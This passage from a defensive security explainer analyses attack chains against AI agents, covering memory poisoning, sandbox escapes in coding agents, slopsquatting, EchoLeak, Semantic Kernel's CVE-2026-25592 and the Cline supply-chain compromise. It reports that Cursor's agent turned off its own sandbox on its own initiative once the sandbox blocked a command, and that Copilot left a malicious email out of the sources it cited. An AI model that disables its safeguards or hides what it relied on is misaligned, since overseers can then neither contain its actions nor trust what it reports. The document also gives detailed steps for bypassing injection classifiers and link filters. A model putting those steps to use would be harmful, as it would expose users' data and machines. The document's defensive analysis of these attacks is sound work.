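| Cursor | A changed copy of the Python interpreter | An extension that looks for interpreters and runs them |
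| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | An extension for the version-control system Git |
| Cursor | A hook, which ties a command to an event in the agent's work | The part of the editor that runs hooks |
| Antigravity | A task definition | The editor, which later ran the task on its own |

The other three findings have different causes. On macOS, Antigravity's sandbox allowed every operation except those on a list of dangerous ones. Codex approved a Git command by its name without checking its arguments. Three of the agents could also reach Docker, a privileged service on the same machine that can start programs outside the sandbox.

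In the four cases in the table, the agent could stay within its rules. Its sandbox allowed it to write in the project folder, and the editor's extensions had always read that folder. Developers have long used project files to specify how to build, test and start a program, so many of these files are effectively code. Cohen and colleagues argue that this arrangement assumed people wrote and reviewed the files, which no longer holds once an agent writes them.

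Cursor's makers fixed their product, and OpenAI fixed the Codex flaw and paid a bounty for it. Google accepted the two reports it received as valid but lowered their priority, because an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a hostile repository. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but it is a weak reason to leave an escape unfixed, because a sandbox is meant to contain an agent that hostile text has already misled. Cohen and colleagues report reproducing each escape but give no success rates.

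A later stage of the same job can also read the stored output. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that when stages of a Codex workflow share a folder, a later stage treats what an earlier one wrote there as trusted context.

### Poisoned memory

Many assistants now keep a memory, which is text that the host program saves from one session and adds to the prompts of later ones. The shop's notes are a simple example. Greshake and colleagues stored part of an attack in such a memory in 2023, and benchmarks now measure how often such attacks succeed.

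*MemoryDojo* (2026) defines the attack formally. *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, and *M*₀ is empty. Before each session the agent retrieves *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the new task and ρ is the memory's search method. The attacker adds one text to one tool result in one session and then does nothing more. If the agent saves the text, it becomes part of *M* and can be among the results of every later search. The attack needs three events to succeed:

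P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) measured how often agents saved hostile text and how often they later acted on it. On average, agents saved the text in 98% of cases, and saved text took effect about 60% of the time when a harmless request later triggered it. Two memory systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, saved less of it because they rewrite text before storing it, which sometimes removes the attacker's instruction. Even so, the lowest rate at which saved text took effect was 28%, for ExpeL with a Llama model.

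*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memory moved their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Without poisoning, the same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly, so an agent's ordinary performance does not reveal this vulnerability. Memory systems that stored text unchanged were the most vulnerable, while those that split it into separate facts were less vulnerable. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text that users typed.

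Some memory designs also give the stored text more authority than it originally had. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, and found HERMES more vulnerable to every class of attack. HERMES saves information liberally and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence from a web page can therefore end up among the developer's instructions.

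*Hidden in Memory* (2026) used hostile documents to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store invented facts about a user. These facts remained in memory and could influence the assistant after the documents were gone. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt worked for some models and attacks but not for others.

These rates come from tests in which the researchers controlled what was in the memory and when a later request would match it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier attack, arguing that its reported success rates came largely from idealised settings. The attack's inventors had reported that agents saved the hostile text over 95% of the time, and that the rate at which agents obeyed it was usually over 70%. A real memory may hold thousands of honest entries that compete with the hostile one, making it less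 likely to be retrieved. However, the attacker can wait, and each new session is another chance for a request to match the hostile entry.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually use some code written by others, which they install as packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unused package name on these registries. Coding models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist. In *slopsquatting*, an attacker registers such a name, uploads hostile code under it, and waits for someone to install it.

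This attack does not need prompt injection, because the model invents the package name on its own. When the model adds the name to a project's list of dependencies, no such package exists, so trying to install it only produces an error. If an attacker registers the name a week later, the same line installs the attacker's code. A check before the registration could not have found a hostile package.

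*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five leading models of 2026 invent package names. Across 199,840 pieces of generated Python and JavaScript, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers included at least one such package. These rates are about the same as those of commercial models in 2024. Models with public weights used to do worse but have caught up.

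All five models invented the same 104 names. Shared names are the most useful to an attacker, who can find them by querying one model and then use them to target users of the others.

Attackers have so far made little use of invented package names. The researchers accidentally left their list of these names public for six months, which let them test whether publication attracted attackers. Somebody registered about 1% of the names in that time, and the rate was the same for published and unpublished names. The results rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points from publication. The danger is still real, because at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. After the experiment, someone also uploaded malware under one of the invented names.

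Checking that a package exists before installing it is no defence once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models run locally already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Some of the study's prompts were chosen to invite mistakes, so its results don't describe ordinary use.

A more reliable defence is an allowlist of packages that the project's developers have reviewed. A *lockfile* supports this by recording the exact version of each package and a fingerprint of its contents, so the installer rejects anything else. Someone has to review new entries before they are added, or the lockfile could end up listing the attacker's package.

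### Why a check at writing time is not enough

In all these cases, the model's output could pass a check when it was written. The metadata in LangChain was valid data, Copilot's agent edited a file in a folder where it had write permission, and an invented package name is just a word in a list. The harm depended on what a later program would do with the text, which the program that saved it often had no way to determine.

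By the time the later program read the text, the taint mark was gone, and the program trusted the text because of where it appeared. LangChain treated any object containing the reserved key as its own, and VS Code applied whatever was in the project's settings. Inferring origin from location was reasonable when only people and the program's own code could write to those places. Once model output can reach them too, developers have to restrict what the model can write there or store the output's origin with it.

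### Protected configuration files

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking an agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are, because hooks and helper programs often run outside the sandbox. VS Code instead asks the developer to approve edits to sensitive files. Approval is more convenient when an agent has to set up a new project, but NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions start approving them without reading them. A full block makes sense for the settings that control the agent's own permissions, since an agent rarely needs to change them.

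A blocklist of protected file names doesn't protect files whose names aren't on it. One of the Cursor flaws arose because Git accepts settings from a folder with any name, while the sandbox protected only the usual one. The check must also follow links to the real file. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Wiz found a harmless-looking link could cause six coding assistants to write outside the project.

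Developers can also restrict the programs that read the files. Cohen and colleagues advise running helper programs under the same rules as the agent wherever possible, and NVIDIA suggests putting the entire editor and everything it starts in the sandbox. A hostile settings file may still take effect, but the resulting command then runs inside the sandbox.

### Provenance stored with the data

*Provenance* is the record of which sources influenced a value or a decision. The shop can save it in the same database row as the note:

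```
save_note(
    customer = current_customer,
    text     = call.text,
    source   = "model output, customer message in prompt"
)
```

The host program, not the model, has to fill in the source, for the same reason that it takes the customer's identity from the login session. When the refund code checks for approval, it can ignore any note with this source and use a table that only staff can write to. The false claim from March may still influence the model in April, but the refund code no longer accepts it as approval.

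*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a strict version of this idea. Its system records the origin of each memory when it is written and blocks consequential actions that depend on a value from an untrusted source, unless that value's trust status has been explicitly raised. For example, the system stops an agent from sending data to an address that came from a web page, without having to judge whether the text looks hostile.

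In the paper's tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against the defence, whether the hostile memory had been stored for zero sessions or eight. Without the defence, 51% to 61% succeeded. The researchers also reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded in none of 1,152 attempts against defended agents and in 38.2% of attempts against undefended ones. For one of these attacks, which sends data to an outsider, a model that judged the content let 43.8% of attempts through. The agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the defence.

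These are the designers' own tests. The persistence results also count only consequential actions, so they provide little evidence about false memories that change only the agent's advice. The result for actions is still plausible, because the rule does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

Provenance works much less well as one factor in a search score. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a memory that ranked entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. When similarity scores are close together, a penalty large enough to push down hostile entries also pushes down useful ones. For example, if a useful entry from a web page has a similarity of 0.82 and an irrelevant one typed by the user has 0.78, a penalty of 0.05 for the web page puts the irrelevant entry first.

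In the experiment, none of the entries needed to answer 120 questions survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The attack success rate alone would not have revealed this failure, because a memory that retrieves nothing useful can also look safe. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty has no usable setting. It proposes reserving a fixed share of the search results for each type of source instead, but does not implement this design.

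The host program also has to carry labels over when the assistant rewrites notes. If the assistant condenses ten old notes into one summary, the program should give the summary the label of the least trusted note, even if the other nine came from staff. After a few rounds of this, almost everything in memory would count as untrusted. The shop can avoid that by keeping staff notes in a separate field that model output can't change.

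## How separate weaknesses combine into a chain

The false note that the shop's assistant saved in March did nothing for the customer until the assistant relied on it in April. An *attack chain* is a sequence of steps in which each step supplies what the next one needs.

A step in an attack may require, for example, hostile text in a prompt or write access to a folder. If *K* is the set of everything the attacker has so far, a step that requires the set *R* can run only if *K* contains all of *R*, written *R* ⊆ *K*. If the step supplies the set *S*, the attacker then has everything in both *K* and *S*, written *K* ∪ *S*. The attack succeeds once this combined set contains the attacker's goal.

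Suppose an outside seller wants the addresses of the shop's customers:

| Step | What it requires | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The seller writes instructions into a product description | A seller's account | Hostile text in the catalogue |
| A manager asks for a report on that product | Hostile text in the catalogue | Influence over the model's output |
| The model writes a report that includes customers' addresses | Influence over the output, access to the orders | A report with the addresses in it |
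| The report loads a picture from the seller's website and puts the addresses in the request | A report with the addresses in it, an outgoing connection | Addresses in the seller's server log |

A reviewer who looked at each of these features separately could reasonably approve all of them, because sellers have to describe their products, managers are allowed to see customers' addresses, and reports may contain pictures. The programmer Simon Willison named the three conditions for this kind of leak the *lethal trifecta*. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists them: the application reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside.

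The shop can break the chain by removing one requirement, provided the attacker can't meet it in another way. If the developers block pictures but the assistant can still send email, the seller can get the addresses by email instead. Leaving addresses out of the data for sales reports blocks both routes, because the assistant then has no addresses to send.

### What the model's output contributes

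The model's output can contribute to a chain in five ways:

- It can carry the attacker's text inward. A tool call that opens a web page or an email brings the text into the prompt, where it can influence later output.
- It can choose a privileged tool, which gives the attacker the use of a function they could not call directly.
- It can build the *payload*, the code or text that does the damage. The attacker then only has to describe a script in words.
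- It can move the payload across a boundary, for example from a sandbox to the machine outside it.
- It can instruct the next model. If an email assistant copies hostile text into its replies, the recipients' assistants read that text too.

A model's output can also redirect the same model at a later turn. Brodt and colleagues describe *delayed tool invocation*, in which hostile text leads a model to write a conditional instruction, such as to use a certain tool when the user next says thanks. Some designs prevent an agent from changing its plan in response to a document it has just read. The delayed instruction bypasses these designs because it takes effect only after the user has written something harmless.

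### The confused deputy

At some point in most chains, the attacker needs privileges they lack, and a confused deputy such as TicketOracle's assistant supplies them.

Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a program, kept usage statistics in the folder that held a computer's billing records, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change it.

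The shop's order lookup has the same flaw if it doesn't check who owns the order. The host program is the deputy in that case, because a model on its own has no privileges to misuse.

As a chain grows longer, it gets harder to check whether whoever is behind each request has the right to make it, because the last component may receive an ordinary request from a local program, with nothing to show that an outsider caused it.

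### CVE-2026-25592: a script that left the sandbox

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs model-written Python in a cloud sandbox. The sandbox has its own files, so the plugin includes functions that copy files in and out. These functions run on the host, the machine where the agent runs.

In the framework's .NET version, developers offer a function to the model by adding the marker `[KernelFunction]` to it. Someone had added this marker to the download function by mistake. The model therefore received a description of the function, including the parameter for where to save the file, and the framework accepted any path. Microsoft published the resulting chain in May 2026:

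| Step | What it requires | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the tool that runs Python, with code that creates a script | Injected text in the prompt | A hostile script inside the sandbox |
| The model calls the download function and names the Windows Startup folder as the destination | The script, and a file-transfer function that the model can call | A transfer request with the attacker's chosen path |
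| The function copies the script to that folder | The request, no check on the path, and permission to write there | A hostile script on the host |
| Windows runs the script when the user next signs in | The script in the Startup folder, and a sign-in | The attacker's code running on the host |

The model's output builds the payload in the first step. In the second, it selects the privileged tool and supplies the path that takes the payload across the boundary. The last two steps involve no model. The sandbox also works as intended, since a function outside it fetches the script and the script never breaks out.

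Microsoft broke the chain by removing the marker that let the model call the download function, so a hostile script stayed in the sandbox. The first and last steps would have been poor places to intervene, because the plugin's purpose is to run model-written code, and many legitimate programs rely on Windows to start them at sign-in.

Microsoft added a path check for applications whose own code calls the function. That check would have stopped this attack even with the marker in place, but the model could still have put an attacker's file in any permitted folder, where another program might have run it.

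The plugin's upload function had a similar flaw in the opposite direction. In both the Python and .NET versions, it accepted any path on the host, so injected text could lead the agent to copy login keys into the sandbox. An attacker would still need a way to get the keys out of the sandbox, such as an open network connection. Microsoft describes the path checks for uploads as opt-in, so they protect only applications whose developers turn them on.

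INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) dates the public record to 6 February, three months before Microsoft's analysis, and gives a severity score of 9.9. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) lists version 1.71.0 as the fix. For applications that could not upgrade, it suggests a filter that checks the path in each transfer against an allowlist. It also includes a 9 February assessment in which CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attackers could not reliably automate the attack.

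This attack needs two tool calls in the right order, whereas CVE-2026-26030 needed only one search term. Microsoft gives no success rate for the two calls. The attack also needs someone to sign in, which may rarely happen on a server.

### AutoJack: a model that only opened a page

In June 2026, Microsoft published AutoJack, an attack chain in which the model's output did much less. It targeted AutoGen Studio, a prototyping tool for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems. AutoGen Studio runs on the developer's machine and accepts connections from other programs there.

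The researchers built an ordinary agent that summarises web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a hostile page. The agent opened the page in its browser. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the calculator program under the developer's account.

Three conventional flaws made this possible:

- AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from pages with a local address, which was meant to keep out hostile websites. According to Microsoft, the agent's browser passed this check because it ran on the same machine.
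- The code that checks logins skipped this type of connection, on the assumption that the code handling the connection would do its own check. That code had no such check, so turning on a login requirement in the settings made no difference.
- The connection request contained the command for AutoGen Studio to run. Developers meant this for starting helper programs, but AutoGen Studio ran any command it received.

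Microsoft's explanation of the first flaw is incomplete. A browser normally reports the website a page came from, not the machine the browser runs on. Microsoft says this would have stopped the same page in a developer's ordinary browser, but its post doesn't show why the agent's browser would report anything different.

Microsoft calls the browsing agent a confused deputy because it could reach the local service, which the outsider could not. But the command came from the script on the page, not from the model, so the page didn't need to contain a prompt injection. A check on the model's output would have found only a request to open a web page, which the user had asked for.

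AutoJack is therefore a borderline case. The model's output carried the attacker's text into a browser rather than a prompt. Ordinary code that opened the same address in the same browser, for example to show a preview, would have had the same effect. The model matters more in a variant Microsoft describes, in which injected text from another source leads the agent to visit the hostile page.

AutoGen's developers fixed the last two flaws. AutoGen Studio now keeps the command on the server, accepts only a random identifier for it from the connection, and puts these connections through the login check. Microsoft also recommends running a browsing agent under a separate user account, in a container or on a virtual machine, so that it does not have the developer's access.

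The Hacker News (2026) found the vulnerable code in two pre-release versions on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Microsoft says the code was never in a PyPI release, which is true of the stable version it inspected, 0.4.2.2. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so a normal installation was safe, but anyone who had installed either pre-release was vulnerable. When the article appeared, PyPI still had no fixed version.

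### Plugin4Shell: a chain without model output

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, four coding agents that install plugins from marketplaces. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can record the exact *commit*, a saved version of the code that Git identifies by a long hash. Users should then receive only the reviewed code. The agents requested the recorded commit from Git but did not check which version they received.

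An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch, or line of development, named with the commit's hash. If the attacker also made that branch the repository's default, Git could select it instead of the commit, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Gemini CLI had a different form of the same error.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. The hostile code could therefore reach a user who had done nothing since installing a harmless plugin, when the marketplace next recorded a new version. An attacker could realistically gain control of a popular add-on, because AIR had earlier published its own, which spread to more than 26,000 agents.

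Plugin4Shell is a chain because an attacker who controls the repository can create a misleading branch, which then causes the update to install the wrong code. No step uses model output, and the attack would work even if the model were switched off while the updater ran. It therefore falls outside the class of attacks examined here, even though it targets AI agents. The agents' access to files and keys affects only how much damage the plugin can do. If the plugin later put instructions into a prompt, that would start a second chain, which would involve the model's output.

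The repair is equally conventional. The agent has to compare the commit it fetched with the recorded one. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. At the time, Copilot had no fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches named like commits, but ilSoftware.it notes that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

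### How unreliable steps add up

Windows runs a script in the Startup folder every time the user logs in, but a step that depends on a model may fail. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose a chain has three model-dependent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and its other steps always work. If the three steps are independent, one attempt succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.125)²⁰, or about 93%.

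Adding another unreliable step to the chain helps the defender only a little. A fourth step that works half the time halves the chance of success per attempt to 6.25%, but at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 72% of the time. Removing the marker in Semantic Kernel reduced the chance of the second step to zero, so the chain would fail however many times an attacker tried it.

Both assumptions of independence are doubtful. Within one attempt, a model that has followed the first hostile instruction may be more likely to follow the next. If the three steps always succeeded or failed together, an attempt would succeed 50% of the time rather than 12.5%. If following the first instruction instead made the model more likely to refuse a later one, the chance would be below 12.5%.

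An agent may also retry a step within the same attempt. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack on Cursor in which hidden text on a web page led the agent to propose a command that the user could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time. In the illustrative chain, one independent retry per step would raise each step's chance of success to 75% and the whole chain's to about 42%.

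Attempts are not independent either, because some targets resist the attack better than others, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. Suppose half of all applications resist it completely, and the chain works in 25% of attempts on the rest. The average success rate is still 12.5%, but 20 attempts on one randomly chosen application would have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

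The 20 attempts may also be spread across 20 people, since a hostile web page gets a new attempt whenever another user's agent reads it. The chance that the attack succeeds against at least one of them is then 93%, while each user whose agent reads the page once faces a 12.5% risk.

Failed attempts can alert the defender. If every failure has a 10% chance of leading someone to remove the hostile text, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 93% to about 58%. Logging failed tool calls is therefore useful even though it doesn't block any attempts.

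### The promptware kill chain

Security specialists often divide an attack into stages called a *kill chain*, a military term that the defence company Lockheed Martin applied to computer attacks in 2011. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) proposed such a scheme for attacks on applications built on language models. They call prompts that work like malware *promptware*. This first version of the paper by Brodt and colleagues, from January, had five stages. By mid-February, the researchers had added reconnaissance and command and control, for a total of seven.

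The last column of the table shows the number of entries for each stage in the revised paper's list of 36 studies and incidents, which date from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the prompt | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid | 33 |
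| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to find out which tools and data are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in the assistant's memory or in data it will read again | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised application | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or money | 36 |

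In a traditional attack, reconnaissance comes first because the attacker studies the target before breaking in. In an attack through injected text, it comes after access, because the attacker uses that text to make the model explore the application. Attackers who already know the application can skip reconnaissance. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. Brodt and colleagues don't treat the order as fixed and say that attackers may skip or merge stages.

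The scheme's main contribution is to direct attention to the stages of an attack that follow prompt injection. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for the website Lawfare, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should assume hostile text will get in and concentrate on stopping the later stages. Brodt and colleagues found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

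They also conclude that every defence that prevents a stage makes the application much less useful. CVE-2026-25592 is a counterexample, because nobody had intended the model to have the download function, so users lost nothing when it was removed.

In the paper's table, 22 of the 36 cases went through at least four stages and none went through more than five, although the abstract gives the count with at least four as "at least 21". The share with four or more rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. Brodt and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks have evolved into multi-step campaigns. The evidence is weak because they selected prominent cases, many of which were researchers' demonstrations, and because the rise after 2024, from 58% to 71%, is small for so few cases.

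The number of stages does not measure harm either. One attack on the coding agent Devin had only three stages, but it ended with the attacker's malware running on the agent's machine.

The scheme records how far an attacker has got, but not which component failed. In CVE-2026-25592, the injected text counts as initial access and the running script as the objective. The script's move from the sandbox to the host might count as lateral movement, but the scheme has no category for the mistaken marker that allowed it. The scheme uses "privilege escalation" to mean getting past the model's refusals. This attacker gained privileges through a confused deputy and may never have met a refusal.

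Even the paper uses the term loosely. Its table lists privilege escalation for some attacks because a product automatically retrieved a document or called a tool, which is not a jailbreak by the paper's definition.

Promptware also has to begin with a hostile prompt, so the scheme leaves out harmful output with other causes, such as an invented package name or a miscopied order number, even if the later steps are the same.

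In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, the security company Kodem welcomes the scheme but objects that it relies too heavily on the comparison with malware and contains too little about the architectural controls that prevent damage. The objection about controls is too strong for the revised paper, which rates 21 kinds of defence, many of them architectural. The objection about malware is fairer, because promptware depends on the application's own tools for its first effects. A developer who wants to know which function to remove therefore needs a list of what each tool requires and supplies, which the seven stages do not provide.

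## Attack chains in deployed products

Office assistants, software release pipelines and coding agents on developers' machines all process text from outsiders while holding privileges those outsiders lack. Researchers have built working attack chains for all three, mostly against their own test accounts. In the clearest case of real harm, the February 2026 compromise of the coding tool Cline put unwanted software on other people's machines.

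### EchoLeak: data that left in an image request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. The host program searches these for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Only employees can question Copilot, but the search may find emails that outsiders have sent them.

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security used this opening to build EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack chain that uses one email to send company data to the attacker's server. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the steps. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and the employee's browser displays them.

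| Step | Obstacle | How the attack got past it | Needs model output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the mailbox | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI | No |
| An employee asks a question, and the search returns the email | The email has to match the question | The email repeated its instructions under headings for many common workplace topics | No |
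| Copilot's reply includes an image whose web address contains sensitive data | A filter that removes external links and images | Markdown has a second notation for both, which the filter missed | Yes |
| The browser loads the image | An allowlist of sites that may supply images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address on request | No |

The model selected the most sensitive item in the prompt and wrote an address that contained it. It also left the email out of its list of sources, because the email contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it. The other steps were ordinary software behaviour. The chain used Copilot and the Teams service as confused deputies. Copilot had the employee's right to read company data, and the Teams service was on the allowlist.

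Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt, so the researchers filled the email with many headings.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia's account supports a narrower claim, that the attack could leak anything already in the model's context, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved for the employee's question. A question about a merger would therefore have exposed much more than one about the canteen menu.

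Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it affected a deployed product, but they report that Microsoft found no evidence of attacks on customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check either statement, though Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

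Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text in the prompt so that the model treats it as having no authority. The model may still follow instructions in that text, as it may with other ways of marking data. They also report that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of some prompts. This removes the hostile text entirely, but some useful answers are lost.

Blocking outside images on the page would also have stopped the automatic leak, no matter how the model wrote the address. An employee could still have clicked a hostile link, so the page would have needed a rule for links too.

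A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, shows that fixing only the page is not enough. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address with those messages in it. The model's output both selected the data and triggered the request. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have shown it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

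### Cline: from a public issue to a malicious release

Cline is an open-source coding agent developed on GitHub, where anyone can open an *issue*, a public bug report or request. GitHub also runs automated jobs, called *workflows*, in response to events in a project. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that sent each new issue to Claude for *triage*, the initial sorting and answering of reports. The workflow used Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs the Claude Code agent inside GitHub workflows.

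The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt and gave Claude a tool for running shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, compares this to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

The triage workflow could not change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a *cache*, a store of files that workflows keep to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run code in the triage workflow could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the *tokens*, or access keys, used to publish Cline.

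The security researcher Adnan Khan found this chain and described it in *Clinejection* (2026). The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Needs model output? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens an issue with instructions in its title | No | Khan did this in a copy of the project, but nobody has shown that the attacker did |
| Claude runs a command that starts the outsider's code | Yes | Khan did this in the copy too |
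| The code replaces files in the shared cache | No | Nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in a way that suggests it |
| The nightly workflow loads the files, and the code copies the publishing tokens | No | Somebody later used one of these tokens |
| The outsider publishes an altered version of Cline | No | Cline's maintainers confirmed it |
| Installing that version also installs another program | No | Cline's maintainers confirmed it |

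The attack needed the model's output for only one step, and that step worked in all of Khan's tests, though he doesn't say how many he ran. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's 2025 competition. Khan's title looked like a tool error followed by a routine installation step, and the workflow placed it directly in the developers' prompt. The title's wording and placement may both have made it more convincing than a typical competition entry.

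### Who did what

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline's maintainers. He got no substantive answer, so he published his findings on 9 February. The maintainers removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing their tokens, but they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one valid. The management page they used to check their work didn't display the exposed token.

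On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to have working tokens for Cline. Khan told the maintainers, who replied the next day that they had replaced all the tokens. However, one token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. That version was available for about eight hours before the maintainers published a clean one and revoked the token. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also attributes the release to an unauthorised party with a compromised token.

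Khan did not publish the altered version. He states, in an update preserved by the AI Incident Database, that he tested only on a copy and did no overt testing on Cline's repository. According to the newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, another bug hunter came across Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw, and used it against Cline. Cline's maintainers refer only to a "third party" and have not confirmed this account.

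It is also uncertain whether the attacker came in through the triage agent, because the public evidence for the model's part in the real attack is circumstantial. Khan calls the agent the most obvious route, and the failed nightly runs suggest that someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps with a tool Khan had published. An issue title was an easy way to do that tampering.

### What the altered release did

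The attacker left Cline's program unchanged and added one instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Nobody has published the number of machines affected, which could be lower than the number of downloads because automated builds may download the same package repeatedly. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installations.

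Rizwan describes the payload as benign and OpenClaw as no security risk. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells monitoring for such attacks, considers OpenClaw a dangerous foothold because it has broad access and keeps running in the background. He points to a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29, but it probably did not affect these victims, since the attacker's instruction installed the latest version in mid-February. In an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Plate (2026) rated the overall impact low.

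It seems right to call the impact low, but "benign" is too generous, because the attacker installed a powerful agent on machines whose owners hadn't asked for it and could just as easily have installed something that stole their passwords. The maintainers compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. They also state that nobody accessed or stole user data.

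### Where Cline could have stopped it

Removing the agent's shell tool would have been the simplest way to stop the chain, because an agent can read and label an issue without running commands. Khan also recommended that release workflows not use the shared cache, and that nightly versions have their own package names and tokens. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly tokens could also publish production versions, so an attacker who had one could skip the approval.

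Cline's maintainers removed the triage workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing tokens. They now test that a replaced token no longer works, and they allow npm releases only through GitHub's automation, which uses short-lived credentials and attaches a signed record of where each version came from.

According to Likhith, earlier releases had used this method, but the attacker published with the old token, which npm still accepted. The missing record helped StepSecurity's monitoring flag the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but nothing stopped people from installing it.

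### Later findings in build automation

In June 2026, after the Cline attack, Microsoft (2026) described another flaw in Claude Code Action that could expose the keys available to a workflow. Claude's shell tool ran in a sandbox, and the action removed keys from the environment of the commands it started. But the file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the agent's own process. Linux lists a process's environment variables in a special file, so Claude could use this tool to read the keys.

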